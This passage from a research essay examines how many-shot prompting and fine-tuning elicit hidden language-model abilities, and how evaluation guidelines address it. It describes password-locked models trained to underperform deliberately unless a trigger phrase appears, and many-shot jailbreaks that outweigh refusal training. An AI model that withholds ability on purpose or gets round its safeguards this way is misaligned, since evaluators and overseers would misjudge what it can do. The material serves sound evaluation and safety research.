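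To make a fairer comparison, Ghosh and colleagues invented six languages that could not have been in any model's training data. In one, every string consists of blocks of digits. One kind of block is 31 or 123, another is 65 or 645, and a third is 87 or 987. Further rules govern the order of the blocks. They gave between 1 and 1,024 strings, without instructions, to 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned for up to 50 passes and used the results from the best pass.

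The probability that a model gives to a correct string isn't a fair measure here, because fine-tuning and prompting change that probability in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues instead checked how often the model found a correct string $s$ more probable, and so gave it a lower loss, than a string $s'$ with one mistake in it:

$$\text{AUC} = P\left(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\right)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

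After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. The prompting scores varied much more. The experimenters ranked the models on prompts of up to 32 strings so that they could include those with short context windows. The average was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but only 0.59 for Llama 3. Newer models weren't always better, since Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6 and the older Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.75. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, and its lead grew as the number increased. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

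An evaluator who only prompted Llama-3.1-8B would conclude that it could hardly learn this grammar. That is true of learning from a short prompt, but the model can learn the grammar when fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Because the language was new, the model must have learned its rules during fine-tuning, so the difference between its prompted and fine-tuned scores doesn't come from an ability it already had that prompting failed to elicit.

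The choice of symbols also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but wrote it in tokens that models rarely see in training, Qwen2.5-7B's prompting scores fell to their lowest level, while its fine-tuning scores fell much less. A poor many-shot score on an invented task can therefore result from unfamiliar symbols as well as from a difficult rule.

### Inferences from new facts

A fine-tuned model can also fail at questions it could answer with the same information in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new information, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required an inference from it. In one dataset, which describes fictional celebrities, a training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain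 film, and the test asks who directed it. The model got nearly every question right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

That score is below chance, since the model was choosing between four names. The fine-tuned model always preferred the name of some other celebrity whose name had come after their description in the training data. It had learned which names tend to appear as answers, and it followed that pattern instead of the facts. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone would have seriously underestimated what the model could do with the information.

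Prompting also did better on logical deductions and on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer contexts made the model perform worse. Prompting's advantage was smaller on some tests and almost zero when the documents gave only one fact about a category. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including the deductions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words lowered the prompting score considerably, much as rare tokens did in the invented languages.

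Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither method had an advantage outside the training language. They changed one to five grammar rules and tested the models on the altered languages. Both methods did well only with the smallest change. The two results are compatible because a model that can reason about its prompt can work out the answer to a question about Daphne Barrington from the training sentence, whereas the strings of one language don't reveal the rules of another.

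In-context learning can also improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to write out reversals and other consequences of the facts in its prompt, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well as the prompted one, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning on the original data had failed partly because the model didn't work out those consequences during training, although it could do so when the facts were in its prompt.

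Most of these tests concern facts, but a preliminary one used solved examples, as many-shot prompting does. The model had to learn an invented procedure that resembles taking a derivative. For instance, it had to turn

$$\log_{39}(x) \times 64^x$$

into

$$64^x \times \log_{39}(x) + \log_{39}(\log_{39}(x)) \times x^{64}$$

Prompting did better with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number grew. The fine-tuning score kept rising, so the later examples contained something useful that the prompted model didn't learn. The scoring gave credit for partial overlap with the right answer, and the first half of the answer only swaps the two parts of the question, so a model could earn points without learning the whole procedure. Fine-tuning also used only three sets of examples at each size. The result is only suggestive, but it is a direct example of a prompted model's score staying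 flat as examples were added, even though the same model could still learn from them through fine-tuning.

### Models with a password

For most models, nobody knows the best score they could reach, so it is impossible to say how much an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by making models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained each model to answer well when a password came before and after the question, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In symbols, the training data were

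$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, and $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models that supply the answers. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the questions with weak answers carried a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn one particular sentence.

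The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows what an ordinary test would find. A method that doesn't use the password can then be judged by the share of the difference it recovers:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a model scored 60% with the password, 10% without it and 50% after elicitation, the method would have recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

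Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, without the password:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Few, but recovery is incomplete |
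| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability that the demonstration recovered. The result is therefore much clearer than a higher score on Banking77, where a thousand examples supply labels and similar queries as well as a hint about the task. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. The demonstrations seem to have worked more by stopping the model from imitating a weak one than by teaching it particular answers.

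The multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter. A choice between four options carries at most two bits of information, and a model can easily memorise it. A page of working code gives the model much more information about how well it should perform.

Poor demonstrations limited how much hidden ability was recovered, no matter how many were used. Models fine-tuned on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself, but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, even good reference answers left a gap, but it nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that had supplied the hidden behaviour. Chung and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts. Models did better when shown worked solutions they had written themselves than when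 shown solutions from a textbook.

When good demonstrations were missing, Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

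### What the password experiments don't test

All of these recoveries came from fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure how the score changes as demonstrations are added to the prompt, so their results can't show how much many-shot prompting would recover. They say that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough and cite the multiple-choice task. But they had trained the models for that task to do badly even after a correct example, since every multiple-choice prompt in the locking data contained one correctly solved question, whether or not it contained the password.

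In terms of the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, a correct example is normally evidence that the user wants correct answers. Here it appeared equally often before good and bad answers, so it no longer favoured either. With $P^+ = P^-$, the odds stay the same after each example:

$$\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^K = 1$$

If the model applied this lesson to longer prompts, its curve would be flat at any number of examples, even though it still had the hidden ability. It might not apply the lesson that far, because the locking data never included a prompt with a hundred correct answers. Either way, one example failed because of the training, so the failure is little evidence about models that nobody has trained to ignore examples.

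The other locked models have the opposite problem, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to help them resist prompting. They consider these models poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods. Unlocking the coding model with a many-shot prompt would be weak evidence that such a prompt could unlock a more firmly locked model. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have since made this kind of locking harder to undo.

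Real hidden abilities may also differ from these artificial ones. The strong behaviour had been trained recently and was tied to one simple condition, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. In a small test with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures to find a good prompt.

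### What post-training added to GPT-4

A 2024 measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how far a model's score on a few-shot test before post-training could fall below its later performance. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering difficult questions with the help of a browser. The model worked as an agent, meaning that a program let it run commands and see the results before it chose its next step.

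The base version of GPT-4, given a few-shot demonstration of how an agent should behave, succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR reports a gain of 26 points, presumably calculated from unrounded scores, and describes it as comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

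METR then tried to raise the June version's score. It improved the tools and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, also with a margin of 6 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently for this kind of work.

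The 26 points are a poor estimate of what prompting in general would have missed. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, didn't try a many-shot prompt, and expected that more effort would shrink the gap. OpenAI's post-training may also have taught the model new skills, so some of the gain may not come from elicitation. METR had also left out some groups of tasks on which an earlier trial had no successes, which may have made the differences between agents look larger. The models are now more than three years old, but a base model's low few-shot score may still partly reflect a poor prompt and partly a lack of training for the job.

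### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A many-shot score measures something the model did, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do with those examples. When estimating what the model could do without the examples' answers, an evaluator can count only the gain that remains under a control, such as having the model label the examples itself.

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of methods that someone might use to get the best from a model, and $S(e)$ the score that method $e$ reaches. Many-shot prompts are only some of those methods, so

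$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} S(e) \geq \max_N S(\text{prompt with } N \text{ examples})$$

Testing more values of $N$ can raise the right-hand side but can't set an upper bound on the left-hand side. Even if the curve is flat from ten examples to ten thousand, another method may do better, such as an eight-word prompt in the case of a password-locked model.

The methods that belong in $\mathcal{E}$ depend on who might use the model. A person who can only send it text is limited to prompts, while a person who has the weights can also fine-tune it. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately define possessing a capability in a way that excludes abilities fine-tuning could easily bring out. But an evaluator who wants to know what could happen if the weights leaked has to include those abilities.

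A flat curve can also change when how the model uses its prompt changes. Dong and colleagues trained MachineLearningLM on artificial tables in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, but on most real tables the model kept improving up to 1,024 rows, in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens. The flat parts of the original Qwen2.5-7B's curves therefore weren't caused by a limit of its size, though they were still accurate for that model.

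Fine-tuning can't provide an upper bound either. It scored near zero on the fictional celebrities, where prompting was nearly perfect, and it never beat prompting with the same amount of data on Clinic-150. So evaluators should try both and use the higher score, as long as the examples can fairly count as part of the ability they want to measure.

A failed attempt at elicitation can still be evidence that an ability is absent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and knows that a method finds such abilities nine times out of ten. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to

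$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the method works only half the time, the chance is still 11%. Password-locked models show roughly how often fine-tuning succeeds, but no one seems to have published a success rate for many-shot prompting. Researchers could measure it by locking models using training prompts that contain no examples, then testing them with zero to a thousand demonstrations and comparing each score with the score when the password is given. The rate would apply only to models that withhold an ability in a similar way.

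## What evaluation guidelines and model reports say about prompting with examples

METR, Google DeepMind and the EU have all published rules or advice that call for serious effort to elicit what a model can do. None of them specifies how many solved examples to put in a prompt or how many more to try. Documents like these are evidence of what evaluators do or promise to do, but they contain very few measurements of how well any method works.

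### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines for eliciting capabilities contain the most detailed advice. An evaluator who follows them tries to estimate what the model could do after moderate further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model, at least to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a program that lets it reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks. They then improve this set-up on practice tasks and keep a separate set of test tasks for the final score.

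METR sorts the model's remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | On the practice tasks | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds or gets simple formatting wrong | Fix it | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it in a way that should carry over to other tasks, or decide to patch it each time | Patch it if that was the decision, otherwise leave it |

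The evaluator can stop after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with either all the other major causes of failure or the top five.

METR doesn't mention worked examples, but its distinction between spurious and real failures suggests which ones an evaluator may add. A gap in the model's knowledge is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would fill it, so a fixed set of demonstrations of how to use the tools would be acceptable. METR counts a failure as real if the model lacked hints that apply only to one task. A failure on Banking77 that only a thousand of its examples could fix would therefore be real, and the evaluator would keep the lower score.

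This agrees fairly well with the distinction between eliciting an ability and supplying it. METR also treats ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task, so if examples help only by showing which of two readings the user wants, the evaluator should rewrite the instructions. But slow recognition, as in the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, is an exception. Under METR's rules, it would count as a real failure, because the rules depend on whether a remedy works across tasks, not on what the model already knew.

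At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In a companion protocol, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. The evaluators don't have to rule out lucky discoveries, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find a good one within a week.

Many-shot prompting is a predictable improvement on some tasks but not on others. Bertsch and colleagues found gains in classification, so an evaluator who had tested a similar task with only ten examples could hardly sign the declaration. An evaluator testing school mathematics could more reasonably sign it, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct barely improved there after the first four examples.

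METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects. It suggests having a second team try to beat the score, and running the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the result. If the procedure included many-shot prompts, the test on the locked model would help show how often they recover a hidden ability.

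### How much effort is enough

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write that an evaluation should reflect the abilities someone could get from a model with as much further work as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". That work can include fine-tuning, prompting techniques and more computation when the model answers. To show what a poor set-up can miss, they cite a study in which tools, written reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

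Shah and colleagues admit that this standard doesn't set a stopping point, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. They think it would probably be excessive for a cautious evaluator to put in more work than any attacker would, and a poor use of effort that could go into safety. They leave open how much work is right. For many-shot prompting, this means an evaluator has to estimate how many good examples an attacker could get.

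In the EU, elicitation is part of a formal commitment in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

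Companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of under-elicitation. The Code lists methods including fine-tuning, better tools, more computation and prompt engineering. Prompt engineering presumably covers solved examples, though the list doesn't mention them. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model.

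The Code's definitions make this requirement stricter than it sounds. "Best practice" is what providers accept among themselves, while "state of the art" means the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice. A company therefore couldn't defend a five-shot test just because its competitors also use five shots. If published experiments show that hundreds of examples reliably raise scores on a similar task, the Code seems to require the company to try them, provided a relevant attacker could do the same. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the company should have enough time.

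Signatories also have to tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, how they elicited each model's abilities. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If those inputs are complete prompts, the AI Office can count the examples in them. The public may learn much less, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

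UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises how the British government's AI Security Institute approaches the same problem. The techniques it lists include prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. The Institute cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Solved examples aren't on the list, but the Institute's researchers are supposed to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, and someone who stopped after trying five examples wouldn't have done that. The researchers also report negative results to each other, so finding that more examples didn't improve performance on one task could save colleagues from repeating the experiment on a similar one.

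NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document for outside evaluators that treats elicitation experiments as a separate step in running an evaluation.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one model each. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found something to list for three of them:

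| Model | Prompting | Other methods | Number and choice of examples, or whether more were tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Prompts revised after studying failures, in tests related to weapons of mass destruction | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, tools, versions that don't refuse | Not listed |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Used where relevant, but the report doesn't specify in which tests | Repeated attempts, tools, extra training | Not listed |
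| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Open-ended and multi-turn prompts, in weapons and cybersecurity tests | Repeated attempts, tools, programs that make the model review its work | Not listed |

The comparison lists shot counts as "Not Mentioned" for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max. It is only a summary, so the developers' own reports may still include them. All eight models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may disclose more about their newer ones.

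The same summary does give the number of attempts for several tests. For GPT-5, one measure was pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt would then solve the task with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

Readers need to know about the twelve attempts to interpret the 72%. They also need to know the number of examples, which can matter almost as much on some tasks.

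There may be a good reason to use no examples. All three models in the table can reason at length before answering, and Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions can lower the scores of such models. But if the report doesn't mention examples, a reader can't tell whether the developer tried them and found that they lowered scores, or never tried them.

### The argument from the shared context window

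The main argument for many-shot tests is that users have the same context window as evaluators. If a thousand examples bring out a dangerous ability in a test, anyone with those examples can bring it out in ordinary use, without access to the weights or permission to fine-tune. METR similarly argues that a model's many users will try many ways of prompting it, and that it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might find.

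Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the laboratory could discover a technique that needs only the ordinary interface to the model. Many users could then suddenly gain abilities that the developer never tested for. A many-shot prompt fits this description well because it is only text. One person could spend months collecting the examples and post the file online, and everyone else would only need to paste it in.

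Attackers can also use a long prompt, called a many-shot jailbreak, to exploit in-context learning and make a model give answers that its developer trained it to withhold. Shah and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to these attacks. In Arora and colleagues' results, post-training gives discouraged behaviour a low prior, and the examples in a jailbreak may work by outweighing it.

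A jailbreak mostly changes whether a model refuses, however, and developers can test its abilities more easily by using a version without refusal training, as Anthropic did in some of its weapons tests. The Code also requires companies to give their evaluation teams suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Many-shot jailbreaks matter more to outside evaluators who have only the public version, since they might otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

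The force of the argument also depends on why the developer believes the model is safe. Shah and colleagues distinguish a case based on inability, in which the model can't do the dangerous task, from one based on safeguards such as monitoring. A single many-shot prompt that gets the model to do the task would refute a claim of inability. It would do less to weaken a claim based on monitoring, because a prompt with a thousand harmful examples should be fairly easy to spot. If the weights are public, though, users can run the model on their own computers without anyone else seeing their prompts.

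### Whether people with the examples need the model

One reply is that someone who has a thousand good examples of a dangerous task probably already knows how to do it. UK AISI notes that malicious actors vary widely in technical skill, computing resources, and the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. An expert evaluator with a large set of correct examples may therefore be simulating an attacker who hardly needs the model's help.

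We can make this more precise with the test that Shah and colleagues use for a dangerous level of capability: whether the model significantly increases someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. For a person who has a set of examples $E$, the increase is

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid E, \text{model}) - P(\text{success} \mid E, \text{existing tools})$$

A many-shot score is evidence about only the first term. For example, a random forest did far better than a small language model on the DNA strings in the splice dataset, given the same number of examples. Even if a better language model matched the forest, it would add nothing for someone who could train a random forest, so the many-shot test would have found a real capability that doesn't affect the risk.

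The reply fails when people can get examples without having the skill. Someone who steals a company director's mailbox has thousands of samples of her writing but may be unable to imitate her. A model given those samples might do it well. A thousand messages at 200 tokens each would take 200,000 tokens, which fits easily in the largest context windows. For fraud and personalised manipulation, a test with only a few examples could seriously understate what an ordinary criminal could do with a model.

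It also fails when the danger comes from scale. A skilled forger may write ten convincing messages a day, but a model given those messages as examples may write a hundred thousand. The forger's skill improves the examples, and the model is still just as useful to him.

The reply is mostly right, however, for a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. A novice has no collection of correct laboratory procedures and couldn't tell good ones from bad. An evaluator can learn more about this threat from plain questions, tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A shared file of examples could change that, but a file with hundreds of correct procedures would be dangerous even without a model. The evaluator would then need to find out how much the model adds for a novice who already has the file.

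A state weapons programme is a harder case because it may have decades of private records. Its scientists already have the skill, but a model that learned from the records might help them work faster or solve problems they couldn't solve alone. Many-shot prompting is relevant, though a programme with those resources might well prefer to fine-tune a model on its records.

### Scarce and dangerous examples

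Evaluators may not have the examples they need for a many-shot test, even when the test would be useful. Experts would need years to write and check a thousand correct demonstrations of how to make a dangerous pathogen, and anyone who stole the file would have instructions for making a weapon. No published study seems to measure how scarce such examples are, so this objection to many-shot testing rests on common sense, but it is strong for biological and chemical weapons.

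Evaluators already avoid the most dangerous tasks for similar reasons. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about the process. Evaluators could easily collect a hundred solved questions to use as examples, but these would mostly improve the model's score on multiple-choice questions. If the score rose by ten points, it would be unclear whether the model had become more useful in a laboratory.

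A harmless task of the same kind may be a better substitute. An evaluator could give the model hundreds of examples of planning ordinary laboratory work and measure how much they help. If they barely help, that would be weak evidence that examples of dangerous work wouldn't help either, but if they help a lot, that would be a reason to leave a larger safety margin. Both inferences depend on the two tasks being similar, and the experiments on new tasks suggest caution.

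Examples are much less scarce in cybersecurity because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, so the model can produce its own. Developers already let models attempt the same cyber task many times, with 10 to 50 attempts in Gemini 2.5 Pro's evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a model makes 20 attempts at each of 100 practice tasks and succeeds 10% of the time, the evaluator has 200 successful examples without writing any.

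Such records may even make better examples than an expert's. In the study by Wan and colleagues, Gemini benefited more from its own correct solutions than from the answers alone. Attackers could use the same method, so evaluators can't dismiss many-shot prompting in cybersecurity for lack of examples. But they must keep records of the test tasks out of the prompt, or the model could copy a successful attack.

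A shortage of examples can also mislead evaluators about their own tests. The Code requires evaluators to match what the relevant misusers could do, so if they have 20 examples and a hostile government has 2,000, a curve that stops at 20 doesn't meet that standard. They would have to estimate the rest of the curve, and the part they measured may be almost no help in doing so.

### Long agent tasks

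Many of the most worrying tasks are long. Some tasks in METR's protocol take a person only a few minutes, but the longest takes between 64 and 256 hours. It involves finding a weakness in a network, writing a program that spreads through it, and taking control of the machines. A demonstration of such a task would include every command, its result, and the reasoning in between.

If the context window holds $W$ tokens and a complete record of the task takes $T$, the model also needs about $T$ tokens for its own attempt. The number of demonstrations that fit is therefore roughly

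$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{W}{T} \right\rfloor - 1$$

Suppose a record takes 100,000 tokens. Alongside the record being tested, a window of a million tokens would hold nine demonstrations, and a window of 128,000 would hold none. At 400,000 tokens per record, even the larger window would hold only one. Many-shot prompting with complete demonstrations is impossible for these tasks, and few-shot prompting may be too.

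Each demonstration also takes up space in the context window that the model may need for its own notes and results, so a lower score with examples might mean only that the model ran out of space. METR lists difficulty fitting all the necessary information into the context window as a real failure on long tasks, along with difficulty using information from earlier in the prompt.

An evaluator can shorten the examples by showing one decision, such as how to respond to a particular error message, instead of a whole attack. Each example might then take a few hundred tokens, so hundreds would fit in the context window. They might improve each step considerably, but they wouldn't show the model how to plan a week's work or recover from a mistake it made two days earlier. Summaries of whole tasks would include the plan, but METR warns that summaries can omit information that turns out to matter.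 For long tasks, fine-tuning is probably the better way to use many complete records, because the records don't have to share the context window with the task.

Even a modest gain on these tasks could affect a decision about safety. In its example protocol, METR groups tasks by length, so that level $L$ contains tasks that take people between $4^L$ and $4^{L+1}$ minutes. It adds up a model's average success rates over all the levels and converts the total, also called $L$, into a length of time in hours:

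$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

Suppose that a model succeeds on all tasks of one to four minutes, 90% of those of four to about 15 minutes, 60% of those of 15 minutes to an hour, and 30% of those of one to four hours. Its total is 2.8, so $H$ is about 0.8 hours. If better elicitation raises the success rates on the last two groups by 20 points each and lets the model complete 10% of tasks of four to 16 hours, the total becomes 3.3 and $H$ doubles to 1.6 hours. This would put the model above one hour, METR's very conservative bound for low risk. METR published that bound when models were much weaker, but adding 0.5 to the total still doubles $H$.

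METR designed this protocol for systems that can cause harm largely on their own, and such a system may have no one to give it examples. It could still create its own by recording what worked and consulting the record later. An evaluator can test this by giving the model a series of related tasks with its earlier attempts in view, then comparing its success rate on the later tasks with its rate when it starts each one afresh. If the model does much better with its own records, a test that clears its memory between tasks will understate what it could do over a long period of independent work.

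## How to measure and report a shot-count curve

To measure a shot-count curve, an evaluator needs three separate sets of solved items: examples for the prompt, development questions for choosing how many examples to use, and test questions for the final score. The procedure below combines methods from the many-shot experiments with general guidance on evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) supplies most of the statistics. The best-practice document from NAAIMES covers how to split the questions and record the settings tried. NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft guide the same year, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the guide's three parts covers analysis and reporting.

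In the table, "inference" marks steps that follow from the experiments or from general statistics, not from a published rule about shot counts.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate the prompt examples, development questions and test questions | NAAIMES, for the development and test questions |
| 2. Write one instruction that gives the answer format and all the labels, and use it at every shot count | Inference |
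| 3. Fix the shot counts in advance: zero, the few-shot count in question, then equal multiples up to the limit | Doubling is published practice; fixing the few-shot count first is inference |
| 4. Shuffle the examples several times and use the first $N$ of each shuffle | Bertsch and colleagues |
| 5. Reorder some of the sets to measure the effect of order separately | Inference |
| 6. Record total examples, examples per class and tokens | Upasani and colleagues |
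| 7. Choose the shot count on the development questions and score it on the test questions | NAAIMES, for settings in general |
| 8. Calculate the uncertainty from differences on individual questions | Miller |
| 9. Pad the few-shot prompt to the length of the long one and test it again | Inference |
| 10. Report the gap, the score at the largest count, and whether the curve was still rising | Reporting the best and largest-count scores follows Bertsch and colleagues; the rest is inference |

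### Shot counts and example sets

Multiplying the shot count by a fixed factor at each step works better than adding a fixed number, because several of the measured curves rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. It also takes little extra compute. Doubling from 1 to 1,024 gives eleven prompts that together contain only 2,047 examples, about twice as many as the longest one. The zero-shot score needs its own place at the left of the graph because zero has no logarithm.

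Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the training set ten times and took the first $n$ examples of each shuffle, so each longer prompt includes all the examples from the shorter ones. If they had drawn new examples at each count, the score could dip at 100 examples just because those 100 were worse than the previous 50. Zou and colleagues also built each prompt by adding to the shorter one.

The position of new examples matters. Adding them at the end lets the evaluator reuse the model's stored processing of the shorter prompt, but it changes the examples nearest the question each time the shot count increases. Models tend to favour nearby information, so it would be worth repeating one or two shuffles with the new examples at the front.

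Scores vary with both the choice of examples and their order. Testing five sets of examples, each in two orders, would separate the two effects. The difference between two orders of the same set comes from the order and any randomness in the model's answers, and the remaining differences between sets come from the choice of examples.

The report should give both total and per-class counts, because "70 shots" can mean 70 examples or 70 for each class. An average per class can also hide missing labels. With 77 equally common labels, a random draw of 77 examples contains one per class on average but leaves out about 28 labels. The evaluator should state how many labels are missing and whether the draw was balanced. Upasani and colleagues found that random draws from the whole dataset did better than balanced ones, though they note this may partly reflect gains on common classes.

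Token counts are necessary because examples differ so much in length. In the same study, 32 worked solutions to science questions took up to 14,700 tokens, about as many as 620 Banking77 examples. NAAIMES also points out that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression. An evaluator should record the provider and check that it didn't cut off the longest prompts.

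### A fair zero-shot baseline

A poor zero-shot prompt can make the whole curve misleading. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Upasani and colleagues measured 38.8% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without examples, 93.7% with four and 93.5% with 32. The whole gain of about 55 points came from the first four examples. The model can hardly have learned that much science from four questions, so the examples probably showed it how to write the answer, as in the information extraction tests.

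An evaluator should therefore run two zero-shot tests, one with the usual prompt and one with an added instruction that gives the answer format and lists every permitted label. That instruction should stay in the prompt at every shot count. If it appeared only at zero shots, the curve might dip just because the first few examples didn't make up for the missing label list.

### Calculating the gap

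Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of shot counts, $N_{\text{few}}$ the few-shot count whose adequacy is in doubt, and $S_{\text{dev}}$ and $S_{\text{test}}$ the scores on the development and test questions. The elicitation gap is then

$$N^* = \arg\max_{N \in \mathcal{N}} S_{\text{dev}}(N), \qquad G = S_{\text{test}}(N^*) - S_{\text{test}}(N_{\text{few}})$$

The evaluator chooses $N^*$ without looking at the test questions. If two counts tie, the evaluator should choose the smaller one because it takes less compute. With a reasoning model, $N^*$ may be zero, in which case $G$ measures how much the few-shot examples hurt performance. $G$ can also be slightly negative by chance. The evaluator should report negative values unchanged, since replacing them with zero would make the average gap too large.

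This gap measures how much the same model gains from a different number of examples. To find out how much of that gain comes from an ability the model already had, the evaluator also needs the controls that relabel or replace the examples.

NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute numbers usually matter more. For a shot-count curve, an equal split between tuning and test items is probably better. There are only a few settings to choose between, and picking the wrong one of two shot counts that perform almost equally makes little difference, whereas a small test set makes the estimate of the gap imprecise.

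### Sampling error

Test questions are a sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}} \approx 0.025$$

A score of 80% on 250 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 85%. Close to 0% or 100%, an interval calculated this way can include impossible scores. For 249 right answers out of 250, it would extend to 100.4%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for such scores. In this example, the Wilson interval runs from 97.8% to 99.9%.

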